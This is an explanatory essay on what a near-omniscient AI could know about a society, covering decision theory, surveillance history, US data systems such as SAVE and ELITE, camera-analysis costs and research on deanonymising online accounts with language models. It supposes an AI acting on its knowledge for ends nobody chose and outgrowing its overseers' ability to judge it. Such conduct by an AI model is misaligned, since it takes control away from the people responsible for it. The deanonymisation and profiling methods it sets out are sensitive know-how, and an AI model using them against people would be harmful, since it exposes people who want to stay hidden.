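# A functionally omniscient AI: what it would mean for an AI to know nearly everything about a society, and what power that would give

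## What "functionally omniscient" means

A functionally omniscient AI is a hypothetical system that knows so much about a society that perfect information would hardly improve decisions based on its knowledge. It would know, or could work out, what matters for a given purpose, such as which firms are about to fail, how a district will vote, or what price a particular person would accept, but it would not know everything. Such a system is of interest because of what its knowledge would let its holder do. The holder is whoever can act on what the AI knows, which may be a government, a company or other small group, or the AI itself.

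"Functionally omniscient" has no settled definition. People who write about AI use "omniscient" loosely, whether they are hopeful or alarmed. *AI as Social Technology*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, lists "omniscient bureaucracies of terror or wonder" among the stories it finds unimpressive. That criticism is fair as long as the word stays vague. Two existing ideas make it precise enough to measure: the value of information, from decision theory, and epistemic efficiency, from writing on the risks of advanced AI.

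### Literal omniscience and the functional kind

Philosophers of religion usually define omniscience as knowledge of every true proposition, as in the opening of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Omniscience*. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814), the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined a physical version of the idea, an intelligence that knew all the forces of nature and the position of everything in it at a single instant, and could analyze these data. For such an intelligence "nothing would be uncertain", because it could calculate both the past and the future. No machine inside the physical world could match it. One reason, which Heninger and Johnson give in *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, is that tiny measurement errors grow exponentially in chaotic systems.

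Some theists require less of an omniscient being than Laplace did. A long-standing puzzle is how anyone can act freely if God already knows what they will do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, perhaps the most widely accepted reply in recent years is that omniscience does not extend to the future. Peter Geach held that there is no future to know apart from "present trends and tendencies". In another version, all God knows about the future is how probable each possibility is. Such a being would know every present fact but would still have to forecast the future.

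Functional omniscience is an even lower standard, and it depends on what the knowledge is used for. A tax office needs to know who earned what, and a party that wants to win an election needs to know which voters are wavering and over which issue. Neither needs to know the positions of atoms. The term is therefore always relative to a society and a set of decisions. An AI might know enough to collect taxes in one country but far too little to fight a war against another.

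### What perfect information is worth

The value of information is how much better one's best decision turns out, on average, for having learned something first. Its ceiling is the value of perfect information. Let *i* stand for the possible actions, *j* for the possible states of the world, pⱼ for the probability of state *j*, and Rᵢⱼ for the payoff of action *i* in state *j*. Then

EVPI = Σⱼ pⱼ · maxᵢ Rᵢⱼ − maxᵢ Σⱼ pⱼ · Rᵢⱼ

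The first term is the average payoff of someone who learns the state and then picks the best action for it. The second is the payoff of someone who has to pick one action without knowing the state.

For example, an employer might face a 50% chance of a strike. Preparing costs 20 and prevents all loss, while a strike costs 100 if the employer hasn't prepared. Without a forecast, the employer prepares and pays 20, because not preparing would cost 50 on average. With perfect knowledge, the employer prepares only when a strike is coming, which is half the time, and pays 10 on average. The value of perfect information is the difference, 10.

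Suppose the employer now has a forecaster who is right 90% of the time, whether or not a strike occurs. Half the time, the forecaster predicts a strike, and the employer spends 20 on preparing. The other half of the time, the forecaster predicts no strike. One in ten of those predictions is wrong, so going unprepared costs 10 on average, which is still less than preparing. The overall average cost is 15.

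Weather forecasters have a scale for such results. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, a note for the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, give a score of 0 to a user who knows only how often an event normally occurs and a score of 1 to a user with a perfect "oracle". The 90% forecaster closes half the gap between 20 and 10, so scores 0.5. On this scale, functional omniscience is a score close to 1 across the decisions that matter to the holder.

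A forecaster's value is not proportional to its accuracy. In the strike example, a forecaster who is right 80% of the time is worth nothing, because when it predicts no strike, the expected loss from going unprepared is still 20, the same as the cost of preparing. At 99% accuracy, the average cost falls to 10.5 and the score rises to 0.95. The same forecaster is also worth different amounts to people whose preparation costs differ.

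| Cost of preparing | Average cost with no forecast | With a 90% forecaster | With perfect knowledge | Score of the 90% forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 20 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 0.5 |
| 60 | 50 | 35 | 30 | 0.75 |

When preparation costs little, the employer prepares regardless of the forecast, so the forecast has no effect. Palmer and Richardson found the same pattern in real forecasts of rain over Europe: a single high-resolution forecast had no value for users whose precautions were either very cheap or very expensive relative to the loss. They reported that the potential economic value of the Centre's ensemble forecasts, which give probabilities, had doubled in fifteen years, and illustrated the gain as a rise from 0.1 to 0.2. That was a great practical success, but the forecasts were still far from the oracle's, even though the weather does not respond to forecasts.

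A small gap can result from cheap options rather than knowledge. If preparing cost 1, an employer who knew only the odds would lose just half a unit by not having an oracle, yet would be far from omniscient. The test therefore has to include decisions in which ignorance leads to large losses. The result also depends on how the holder chooses. Boncompte Pons (2018), following the philosopher Klemens Szaniawski, notes that the value of perfect information varies with the decision rule, and a holder who dreads a bad outcome may value a forecast differently from one who cares only about averages. The formula also assumes that the list of actions is fixed and that the choice doesn't affect the odds. In practice, an employer who learns that the union's treasurer is in debt gains an ugly new option, and a union that sees the warehouses filling up may change its plans.

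### Doing better than everyone else

The value of information compares a decision-maker with an oracle. Epistemic efficiency, a term from the AI risk theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, compares a decision-maker with other people. *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on the subject, defines an agent as epistemically efficient relative to you, within some domain, if you cannot predict in which direction its estimates will be wrong.

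His example is the number of hydrogen atoms in a star. A superintelligence, meaning an intellect far beyond the human, would not know the exact number. But nobody should expect to know in advance that its estimate will be 10% too high, because the superintelligence could follow any reasoning that revealed the error and would already have corrected for it. The closest everyday comparison is the price of a heavily traded share. Such prices are sometimes badly wrong, but someone who claims a repeatable method for predicting 10% moves a month ahead is almost certainly mistaken.

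A forecaster can be efficient in this sense without being functionally omniscient. Suppose that 90% is the best anyone can do about the strike, because the union's members have not made up their minds. The forecaster is then efficient relative to everybody but still misses half the possible saving. Functional omniscience does, however, roughly imply efficiency. If perfect information would hardly improve a holder's decisions, no rival's knowledge could improve them much either, since no information is worth more than perfect information. An outsider might still catch the holder in errors, but correcting them would gain the holder little.

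The two conditions therefore require different evidence. A contest against the best human forecasters and markets can show that an AI is efficient relative to them, but not how much uncertainty remains in its own forecasts, which is what functional omniscience depends on.

A commenter on the Arbital entry objected that very few arguments about superintelligence depend on efficiency. According to the commenter, neither a system's economic value nor its danger changes in kind when it becomes better than people in every respect. Efficiency is enough to produce many interesting effects, but almost none of them require it. A reply on the same page conceded that the assumption is often stronger than the conclusion requires. The same objection applies to functional omniscience, which is best understood as the far end of a scale. A holder that scores 0.7 on the decisions that matter, in a society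 where everyone else scores 0.1, may already have most of the advantage that a perfect score would bring.

### Four parts that can come apart

The scale combines four components into one number. Coverage is how many of the relevant facts the AI has on record, such as the union's membership, its bank balance and who met whom. Inference is working out what no record contains, such as which members are losing heart. Foresight is predicting what will happen, in this case the strike vote. The ability to act is being able to use this knowledge to change the outcome. For example, an employer who learns of the strike only the night before and has no warehouse to fill loses 100, the same as any other unprepared employer.

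Each can exist without the others. Geach's God has complete coverage but no foresight beyond present trends. A life insurer can predict well how many of its customers will die next year, but knows very little about which ones. Yudkowsky's example of knowledge without the ability to act is that a company's share price often jumps when it dismisses a chief executive, because many traders had known for years that the appointment was a mistake. The mistake lasted because they could not profit by correcting it.

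The ability to act can also partly replace foresight. One reader of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* gave the example of an expert pinball player, who keeps the ball where the next shot is controllable without calculating its whole path. Similarly, an employer with enough money can sign a three-year wage agreement and stop worrying about the vote. Others in the same discussion argued that steering a chaotic system takes constant intervention, and that people with their own aims, who react quickly to what is close to them, can cancel a small push with much less intelligence than it took to design. That seems right, and it means that a holder who relies on steering needs lasting access to the people it steers, which depends on its position in society as much as on its intellect.

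### The gap, and who is on which side of it

Knowledge gives power over other people only to the extent that they lack it. If the employer and the union both know how long each could hold out, neither can bluff, and they may well settle at once. If only the employer knows that the strike fund will last nine days, it can reject every offer until the tenth. Economists call it an information asymmetry when one party to a deal knows relevant things that the other doesn't. If two parties both score 0.95, their knowledge gives them little power over each other.

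*Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) traces the point to the sociologist Richard Emerson, who argued in 1962 that power arises when one actor controls resources that another values and cannot easily get elsewhere. The paper applies this theory to companies whose AI systems keep long histories of their customers, and predicts growing "epistemic inequality", or differences in who can observe, model and act on the behaviour of others. It proposes this effect rather than measuring it, and says the effect would depend on how far firms share data with regulators and researchers, and on the legal duties that come with holding the data. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) adds that power also lies with whoever interprets the information and decides which people become visible in it.

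If the gap between an AI and its overseers grows large enough, it may become different in kind from the gaps that institutions already manage. Legislators know far less about monetary policy than a central bank does, for example, but they can still judge its record. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) calls an asymmetry "radical" when it degrades the oversight mechanisms that work in such cases. Legitimacy, accountability and freedom from domination then fail together, because all three depend on the overseers' ability to evaluate the agent independently. Better performance metrics do not solve this, since overseers need the capabilities they lack to judge whether the metrics are adequate. The argument is strongest where results are slow or disputed. A much less capable overseer can still check plain results, such as whether a strike happened.

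The power this knowledge gives therefore depends heavily on who holds it. A government can compel people to hand over records and punish them for what the records reveal. A company or other private group mostly has to work through prices, contracts and access to its services. Neither needs an AI with goals of its own. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues more generally that surveillance and prediction can extend the influence of those who control them while the technology behaves just as its operators intend. It also warns that concentrated power is not in itself a catastrophe, and that anyone who predicts one has to explain why the available means of correction would fail.

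The AI itself is a holder when it acts on its knowledge for ends that no person or institution chose. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) partly supports this idea. It counts AI as a centre of power alongside the state, enterprises and the people, and says AI might in principle come to dominate economic, political and even physical power. For now, it sees AI's power mainly in its influence over what people know and the stories they tell, and it holds that control of knowledge shapes the other kinds of power. But an AI can have this influence without having any aims, so the influence is weak evidence that an AI is already a holder in its own right.

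### Older versions of the idea

The wish to see a whole population at once is much older than computers. In *Panopticon*, a series of letters from 1787, the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham described a circular building with cells around the rim and an inspector's lodge in the middle. Blinds on the lodge let the inspector see without being seen. Bentham wrote that, ideally, the inspector would watch every inmate at every instant. Since that was impossible, the next best thing was for each inmate to believe he was being watched and have no way to find out otherwise. Bentham recommended the design for prisons, factories, hospitals and schools.

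Bentham wanted the panopticon to rely on real inspection as well as on the inmates' belief that they were being watched, though people often remember only the belief. He expected inmates to try small offences first and then larger ones, and so to learn quickly whether the watch was loose or strict. He also wanted the keeper to be watched. The head keeper could observe his subordinates as easily as the prisoners, and the doors were to stand open to the public, "the great open committee of the tribunal of the world", who would judge the keeper in turn. Bentham's inspector has coverage of physical behaviour and the power to punish, but almost no capacity for inference or foresight.

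Governments had a harder task, because their subjects did not live in a ring of lighted cells. *The Trouble with the View from Above* (Cato Unbound, 2010), political scientist James C. Scott's summary of his book *Seeing Like a State*, describes how little the pre-modern state knew about its people, their land or their harvests. Outsiders could not understand local names and measures, so an official who needed to find someone depended on a local guide, who could mislead him. A minister who cannot check an AI's answers would be in much the same position. States responded by making society "legible", with land surveys, censuses, standard measures and permanent surnames. Florence tried to register all its inhabitants and their wealth in 1427, but the attempt failed, largely because people were slow to cooperate. About a third of households in the city declared a second name, compared with only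 a tenth in the countryside, where the state hardly reached.

To make societies legible, states focused on a few features and missed others. France taxed houses by their number of doors and windows, an easy proxy for size, so peasants built houses with fewer openings, which did lasting harm to their health. German foresters who saw forests only as a source of timber replanted them with a single species in straight rows. Yields were excellent for nearly a century, until the soil was depleted and the uniform trees began to fail. Scott thought large companies were just as prone to such simplification, but simplification by companies must be profitable.

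In a letter to Cato Unbound (2010), the political theorist Jacob T. Levy contrasted Scott's planners with those in Friedrich Hayek's economics, who simply lack the knowledge they need. Scott's planners reshape society until they can understand it, and they often succeed, "not in knowing everything, but in knowing much of what they need to". That is very nearly functional omniscience, achieved by changing the society to make it easier to know. A ruler's ignorance also doesn't always protect his subjects. In Cato Unbound's *Perhaps Sometimes* (2010), the economist Brad DeLong recalled Flavius Apion, a landlord under the emperor Justinian whose hired men beat tenants who displeased him. The emperor could do little about it, because Apion also headed his bureaucracy.

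Bentham's inspector and Scott's officials had too few minds to make sense of everything they saw. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* considers an intellect without that limit, one that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every field, including strategy and persuasion, and might use those skills to take control. Bostrom returned to Bentham's idea in a later paper. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis (Nick Bostrom's new paper)*, a forum discussion of it, describes his "high-tech panopticon", in which everybody wears a "freedom tag" and "freedom officers" monitor them so that no individual can use some future technology to destroy civilisation. Bostrom offered this as a remedy for a danger he was not sure existed, and he warned that the same improvements in social control could protect despotic regimes from rebellion.

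## From scattered records to a profile of every person

Bostrom's panopticon would require everybody to wear a special tag. A government or company that wanted to know a whole population today would start with the records people already leave behind. It would have to gather these records, join those that belong to the same person, read them, and infer facts they don't contain. Governments and companies gathered and joined records long before modern AI. Reading them and drawing inferences took human time, and AI can now do both with very little of it.

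### What is already on record

State files are the oldest source. They cover income, benefits, health insurance, border crossings and car ownership, and people have some reason to keep them accurate, since a wrong address can mean a lost payment. But they are narrow: a tax return, for example, shows what someone earned but not their opinions.

Data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal records, fill some of the gaps. Cox (2026), in *ICE to Pay LexisNexis Millions for Data to Feed to Palantir*, reported that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that arrests and deports immigrants, wanted to put LexisNexis records into a system from the software company Palantir. Commercial records can also link a pseudonym to a name without complex analysis. Ball (2026), in *We’re sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, gives the example of someone who uses an X account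 once to log in to a delivery service. That login creates a record linking the account to a real person and perhaps to a home address, and federal agencies can legally buy such data.

Phones and cameras add people's movements to the profile. If a phone is at one address every night and another every weekday, its network operator can work out where the owner lives and works. Licence-plate cameras do something similar for cars. Private firms such as Flock run many of these cameras and hold the footage, with governments as their customers. The Intercept's *The AI Doomsday Future Is Not Inevitable* (2026) discusses how far governments now rely on such contractors.

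AI assistants are the newest source and potentially the richest. On December 2, 2026, OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month. Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (December 2026). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for Meta's rival agent, Muse, in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (October 2026).

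A user who gives an assistant access to their mail, calendar and shopping puts in one place records that an investigator would otherwise have to collect from a dozen sources. People also tell assistants about their worries and what they plan to do next, which hardly any older records contain. The company that runs the assistant holds this data, and its terms of service and privacy law determine what it may do with the data and what it must hand over to a government. Coverage is still thin, though, since 10 million accounts equal about 3% of the population of the two countries.

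### Joining the files

Two records about the same person often share no identifier. A hospital's "J. Garcia" and a landlord's "Juana García Ruiz" may be one woman or two. If both files include an identity number, matching them is simple. If they don't, software scores how well the names, birth dates and addresses agree, and someone must decide what score counts as a match. The software will merge strangers into one profile if that threshold is too low and split one person's records across several profiles if it is too high.

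An American system called SAVE (Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements) shows how quickly a government can join files once it has a shared number. SAVE used to help agencies decide who could receive public benefits. According to EPIC, a privacy group, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and two partner bodies announced an overhaul on April 22, 2025, that would allow "mass status checks" and bring in criminal records, immigration timelines and addresses. EPIC also reports that on May 15 the Social Security Administration agreed to share its records on citizenship and immigration status, including full or partial Social Security numbers.

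According to the American Immigration Council's *Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements (SAVE)* (2026), by March 2026 SAVE drew on eight immigration service databases and others on foreign students, arrivals and departures, and immigration enforcement. States can query it in bulk to look for noncitizens on their voter rolls. Route Fifty's *DHS expanding citizenship system for voter verification, despite concerns about potential disenfranchisement* (2025) reported that SAVE would also keep the names, birth dates and Social Security numbers of citizens whom agencies submit, so checking people adds to the data it holds. A DHS notice allows other parts of the department to receive the data if they need it for law enforcement or intelligence. In separate comments, EPIC called the result "a jerry-rigged national citizenship database".

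SAVE is limited to checking legal status. A Palantir system called ELITE (Enhanced Leads Identification & Targeting for Enforcement) comes closer to a profile. *From Records to Raids* (Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan, 2026) summarises internal ICE documents, obtained by the news site 404 Media, that describe how ELITE works. It uses government databases, brokers' records and the open internet to map possible deportation targets, compile a dossier on each and give a confidence score for the person's current address. Officers' sworn testimony and later reporting indicate that ICE also uses ELITE to find "target rich" neighbourhoods.

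DHS describes ELITE more modestly, as a tool that produces "normalized address data" and is not supposed to be a principal basis for legally significant decisions. That description also keeps it out of the category of AI systems that face stricter oversight. Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues found no public information on ELITE's accuracy or its precise sources, so it is hard to judge how much the system knows. ELITE is therefore good evidence that a government can join files from many origins and send officers out with the result, but not that the result is usually right.

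Legal limits on the sources have not held reliably either. NPR's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (2026) reported on a court case that revealed ICE had given Palantir records from Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Loftus (2026), in *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App*, found that new recruits could use ELITE before passing background checks, and that the government had never published the privacy assessment the law requires. A joined system lets more people look someone up, and some of them will make mistakes or have motives of their own.

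### Reading it all

For a long time, agencies collected far more than they could read. Ball, who worked on the Guardian's reporting of Edward Snowden's leaks, recalls that the director of the US National Security Agency wanted to "collect it all". When the agency had to justify the programme to Congress, the only result it could cite from spending billions of dollars was helping to catch a single $8,500 donation to the Somali group al-Shabab. London has cameras everywhere, but hardly anyone watches the footage, even when the owner of a stolen bicycle wants it checked.

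Software has taken over some of the work of surveillance. The ACLU, an American civil liberties group, describes video analytics that let an operator search a large archive by typing an everyday description, such as a man in a purple shirt with a violin case. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, a study of British practice from November 2026, concludes that intelligence agencies appear to use AI to map relationships, gauge sentiment, and track and predict movement. This conclusion is tentative because the evidence consists of leaks, procurement requests and officials' public remarks. For example, the former heads of the CIA and MI6 have said that their agencies use AI to summarise material and find key information in "a sea of data".

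Much of this is clerical work, so an agency with a hundred million mediocre AI analysts would not need one cleverer than its best human analyst. The blog post *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026), which has a section headed "Country of IRS agents in a datacenter" (the IRS is the American tax authority), argues that AI developers should track mass analysis and de-anonymisation as a risk in much the same way as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

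In a March 2026 essay, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimated what it would cost for an AI to look at one frame every 10 seconds from each of 100 million cameras in the United States. AI companies charge by the token, a small unit of text or image data, and he assumed 1,000 tokens per frame at $0.10 per million tokens. One camera yields about 3.15 million frames a year, or 3.15 billion tokens, which would cost $315 to process. Processing the frames from all the cameras would cost about $31.5 billion a year.

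The number of cameras is uncertain. *I want the deal that the US government got*, a forum post, quotes a court brief from employees of OpenAI and Google in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. The brief put the total at about 70 million in 2018, which would lower Patel's estimate from $31.5 billion to $22 billion. The price of AI affects the estimate much more. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of work at the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a set of tests falls 13-fold a year. At that rate, Patel's $31.5 billion would drop to about $2.4 billion a year later.

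It is less clear whether that rate applies to watching cameras, because Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, measured it on mathematics, science and games of skill. The price of a given level of performance also falls about 75-fold a year when AI first reaches that level, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Recognising a man with a suitcase is not a new ability, so the slower rate may be more relevant. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study in which the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test but only 3.23-fold on another.

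| Assumed yearly fall in price | Cost of reading 100 million cameras one year later |
|---|---|
| 3.23-fold (a harder mathematics test) | $9.8 billion |
| 4.7-fold (abilities two years old) | $6.7 billion |
| 13-fold (Epoch AI's average) | $2.4 billion |
| 24.5-fold (an easier mathematics test) | $1.3 billion |

A large government could pay any of these sums, so the conclusion holds even though the rate is uncertain. Prices may also rise if AI companies stop selling at a loss, as one reader of Roodman and Bye pointed out, but a state that badly wants the result could afford even the original $31.5 billion.

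The larger problem is that this calculation covers only reading the footage. The cameras belong to shops, landlords, transport companies and households, and many store their footage on site. Someone would have to buy access or compel it by law, then keep 100 million connections working. If each frame took up 100 kilobytes, the cameras would send about 86 million gigabytes a day.

A description of a frame also doesn't identify anyone. To follow a woman in a green coat from the station to her office, the system has to recognise her on each new camera, from a different angle and in worse light, and distinguish her from other people in green coats. Sampling one frame every 10 seconds makes this harder. A car at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 140 metres between frames, so it may pass a camera without appearing in any of them. Sampling more frames would solve that, but the cost rises in proportion,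 from $31.5 billion to $315 billion at one frame a second.

Someone also has to act on what the system reports. If each camera raised one false alert a year, the police would receive 274,000 a day. Another reader of Roodman and Bye argued that finished work costs more than the thinking alone, because it includes retries, checks and the person who signs it off, and expected the full price to fall much more slowly. Ball argues that pervasive surveillance is now purely a matter of policy and budgets. He is right about the cost of reading, but getting access to the feeds and following up alerts also take organisation, which does not become 13 times cheaper every year.

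### Putting names to accounts

Some of the most revealing records don't include a person's real name. People write about their health, their employers and their politics under pseudonyms, and companies release data with the names removed. Re-identification means working out which person such a record or account belongs to.

Researchers knew long before modern AI that very little information can single a person out. Latanya Sweeney found that postcode, birth date and gender are enough to distinguish 87% of the US population. In 2008, Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov used a few film ratings per person to match records in a supposedly anonymous Netflix data set to public profiles on IMDb. Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues showed in 2013 that four points in space and time single out 95% of the people in a set of mobile phone records. To name a person whose record is unique, an attacker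 still needs a second source, such as IMDb, that links the same pattern to an identity.

These methods needed tidy data such as ratings or coordinates. Ordinary posts were safer, since a skilled investigator needed hours to read someone's comments and guess who they were. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Swanson and colleagues tested whether large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, could do that work. To avoid exposing people who were trying to hide, they mostly used accounts whose owners had already revealed their names, and they removed the names, links and handles before testing. In other tests, they split one user's history in two and checked whether the AI could match the halves.

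The method has four steps. A model reads a person's posts and lists the facts that might identify them, such as a city, a profession or an unusual hobby. Software then turns each list into an embedding, a string of numbers that places similar texts close together, and retrieves the nearest candidates. A stronger model compares these candidates and picks the most likely match. Finally, the system ranks its matches by confidence, so an attacker can keep only the most reliable ones.

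The two measures of success are recall, the share of findable people whom the system correctly finds, and precision, the share of its guesses that are right. At 90% precision, the AI reached up to 68% recall, while the best older method had almost no recall.

| Task | Candidates | Recall at 90% precision, with AI | Older method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the two halves of a Reddit user's history, a year apart | 10,000 | 67% | 0.4% |
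| Match a LinkedIn profile to an account on the technology forum Hacker News | 89,000 | about 55% | 0.1% |
| Match a Reddit user's posts in different film forums | 9,781 | 8.5% | near 0% |

The test in the last row shows that people become easier to identify as they post more. The AI saw only what people had written about films, and its overall result was weak. Nearly half of the users had mentioned just one film in both places, and the AI identified 3.1% of them. It identified 48.1% of the users with ten or more films in common.

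A larger pool of candidates protects people less than one might expect. In the LinkedIn test, recall fell only from 68.3% with 1,000 candidates to 55.2% with 89,000. Lermen and colleagues extrapolated a recall of about 27% with 100 million candidates, though an estimate that far beyond the data is a rough guess. Reasoning helped most when the system had to be nearly certain. When 99% of its matches had to be correct, search alone identified 4.4% of people, and search with reasoning identified 45.1%.

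Lermen and colleagues also gave an AI agent access to the web and asked it to identify the people behind 338 anonymised Hacker News profiles. It identified 67% of them correctly, and nine in ten of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. At that price, running it on 100 million profiles would cost $100 million to $400 million, far less than Patel's cameras. Lermen and colleagues stress that the AI picks up the same clues as a good human investigator would. But with an AI, nobody has to decide whether a particular person is worth an investigator's time.

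Later studies support the finding but show its limits. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) returned to the Netflix problem and gave AI agents very sparse data. The agents recovered 79.2% of identities, compared with 56.0% for a classical matching method. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) generated 822 artificial interviews based on real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit and had public web pages. The best models identified the person behind 47% to 48% of the interviews. The researchers also took a sample of interviews that at least one model had solved and masked the names of organisations, places and the like. At least one model still identified the person in 85.3% of these.

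But when Wen and Li turned to 1,250 real interviews in which professionals had discussed their use of AI, they could verify only 43 matches, or 3.4%. The true figure could be higher, because some correct guesses may have been impossible to confirm. Still, 3.4% is far below 48%, most likely because most people have not published enough about themselves to be matched. Alex Nyffenegger and colleagues found in 2024 that even the best models also struggled to identify people in anonymised court decisions, though newer models might do better.

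The same bias affects the February 2026 study, because people who link their accounts to their real names probably reveal more about themselves than people who want to stay hidden. Lermen and colleagues accept that this may have inflated their estimate of recall, but argue that the rate of false matches should also apply to people who want to stay hidden. On this evidence, a holder could cheaply identify many talkative people with public careers but would miss most quiet people.

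### Inferring what nobody recorded

A profile can also contain facts that its subject never stated. Lermen and colleagues instructed their models to look first at where a comment appeared, since a single post in a forum for diabetics suggests a diagnosis and one in a forum about Portland suggests where the person lives. They then had the models look for passing remarks, such as a mention of "my wife" or of a shift at the hospital. They told the models to leave out anything already found and to keep traits that are both unusual and lasting.

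Robin Staab and colleagues showed in 2024 that language models can infer location, occupation and income from ordinary online text with high accuracy. AutoProfiler, a later system from Yuntao Du and colleagues, divides the job among four AI agents and extracts personal attributes with 85% to 92% accuracy, according to Lermen and colleagues. Lermen and colleagues also cite a study by Fred Heiding and colleagues in which AI agents searched public sources about a set of people and built comprehensive profiles of 88% of them.

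If each trait in a profile has a 90% chance of being right and the errors are independent, a profile of ten traits is entirely right only 35% of the time. A reader of the profile won't notice the errors. Someone may post in a diabetes forum because a parent has the disease, and the profile will list the poster as diabetic, with nothing to mark the entry as doubtful. This hardly matters to an advertiser, because a wasted advertisement costs almost nothing, but a government that uses such profiles to decide whom to question will harm people by mistake.

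### Rare targets and false alarms

The trouble gets worse when the holder is looking for something rare. Suppose a country of 100 million people contains 10,000 dissidents, and its government has an AI that flags 99% of them and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else. The AI would flag 9,900 dissidents and 999,900 other people, so only about 1% of the people it flagged would be dissidents.

The general formula, with π for the share of dissidents in the population, *s* for the share of them that the test catches and *f* for the share of other people whom it wrongly flags, is

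Precision = π·s / (π·s + (1 − π)·f)

When π is tiny, the accuracy of the list depends almost entirely on *f*. Even a test that caught every dissident would produce a list that was 99% wrong, because it would add only 100 correct names alongside a million false alarms. To get a list that was half right, the government would need to cut *f* from 1% to about 0.01%.

Such a list can still help a government decide whom to investigate, because a person on it is about a hundred times as likely to be a dissident as someone picked at random. But if each investigation took an officer one day, getting through the list would occupy about 4,000 officers for a year. A government that doesn't mind arresting innocent people can skip the investigations.

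More tests would help if their errors were independent. A second test of the same quality would reduce the false alarms to about 10,000 and keep 9,800 of the dissidents, so about half the people on the list would be dissidents. A third test would raise that share to 99%. But tests that draw on the same records tend to make the same mistakes. If a student borrows an activist's phone for a month, every test that uses the phone's location will flag the student. An AI that reads everything can help by checking a source with different weaknesses, such as payroll records that put the student somewhere else.

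Lermen and colleagues face the same problem when most of the accounts they examine have no match among the candidates. Their formula for precision is the one above with an extra term for wrong guesses about people who do have a match. They report that the AI can keep its precision high by declining to guess when it is unsure, and that it would still find 9% of the matches at 90% precision even if only one account in 10,000 had a match. Applied to the dissidents, that would mean 900 correct names and 100 wrong ones.

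The experiment behind this estimate was too small to support it. To reach 90% precision with such rare targets, the system can make no more than about one false match per million accounts, but the experiment included only 5,000 accounts without a match. Even one false match among them would have been far too many, so the estimate must come from a run with none. A run of 5,000 without an error is compatible with a true error rate of up to about one in 1,700, and at that rate fewer than 2% of the matches would be right. Lermen and colleagues note that the measure varies a lot when matches are this rare. Their study shows that abstaining helps, but nobody has yet shown that it helps enough to pick 10,000 people out of 100 million.

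SAVE is a real example of how a small error rate can affect many people. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the system's accuracy, which the immigration service measures by manual review, fell from 99% in 2024 to 98% in 2025. Because SAVE handles so many queries, that one-point drop meant that thousands more citizens would show up as noncitizens and have to prove their status again. The government responded by lowering its accuracy target from 99% to 97%.

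### What the records miss

All this assumes that the records exist. Someone who pays cash, works informally and shares a phone with a cousin leaves few, as does a child or a recent migrant. Records are likely to be thinnest for people who have little to do with officials, as in Florence in 1427, and today also for those who have little to do with banks and employers. People who expect trouble from the authorities also have a reason to avoid leaving records. A holder can mistake a lack of records for a lack of activity, so a government searching for dissidents may miss the people it is looking for.

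Other records are false. Addresses go out of date, clerks mistype numbers, and people lie on forms when the truth would cost them money. When Wen and Li replaced identifying details in their interviews with plausible false ones, the models' average accuracy fell by half. But several models detected that the details were inconsistent, treated them as transcription errors, and still identified the person. A few lies therefore won't reliably protect someone about whom a lot of true information is available. Someone with few records is easier to hide or frame, because there is less for a false entry to contradict.

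An AI can correct some errors by comparing sources, but this is less reliable when sources copy from one another. If a broker bought an old address from a shop and sold it to two other companies, the same wrong address is now in all three companies' files. A system that counts these files as independent sources will give the address a high confidence score, and officers who rely on it will go to a home where other people now live.

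Some knowledge never reaches a file because the people who have it can't put it into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge and said that we can know more than we can tell. An experienced nurse senses that a patient is about to get worse before the monitor shows it. In the case of the strike, the employer's AI might have the union's accounts, its membership list and every message its members ever sent. But even the workers may not know whether the night shift would follow a particular foreman out of the gate until they see his face when he asks. An AI might learn to read the same signs from enough footage of earlier disputes, but a factory that has never had a strike has no such footage.

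## How well lives and public events can be predicted

Even complete records cover only the past, but the holder's decisions depend on what happens next. The holder would want to predict what will happen to a particular person, how public events will turn out, and how people would answer a question or respond to an offer that nobody has yet put to them. AI now forecasts public events about as well as the best human forecasters. Predictions of individual lives are much less accurate, even with excellent data, and accuracy scores overstate how faithfully AI imitates individual people.

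### Who will have a child

Births are a good test case because registers record them almost without error and medical research gives a fair idea of how much depends on luck. *Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports a contest in which 147 researchers tried to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023, using data up to the end of 2020. They first used a survey of people's health, relationships, values and plans, though the organisers knew the outcomes for only 1,382 respondents. Twelve teams then used government registers covering the whole age group, about 6 million people. The registers held data on income, employment, benefits, housing and family ties, mostly going back to the mid-1990s.

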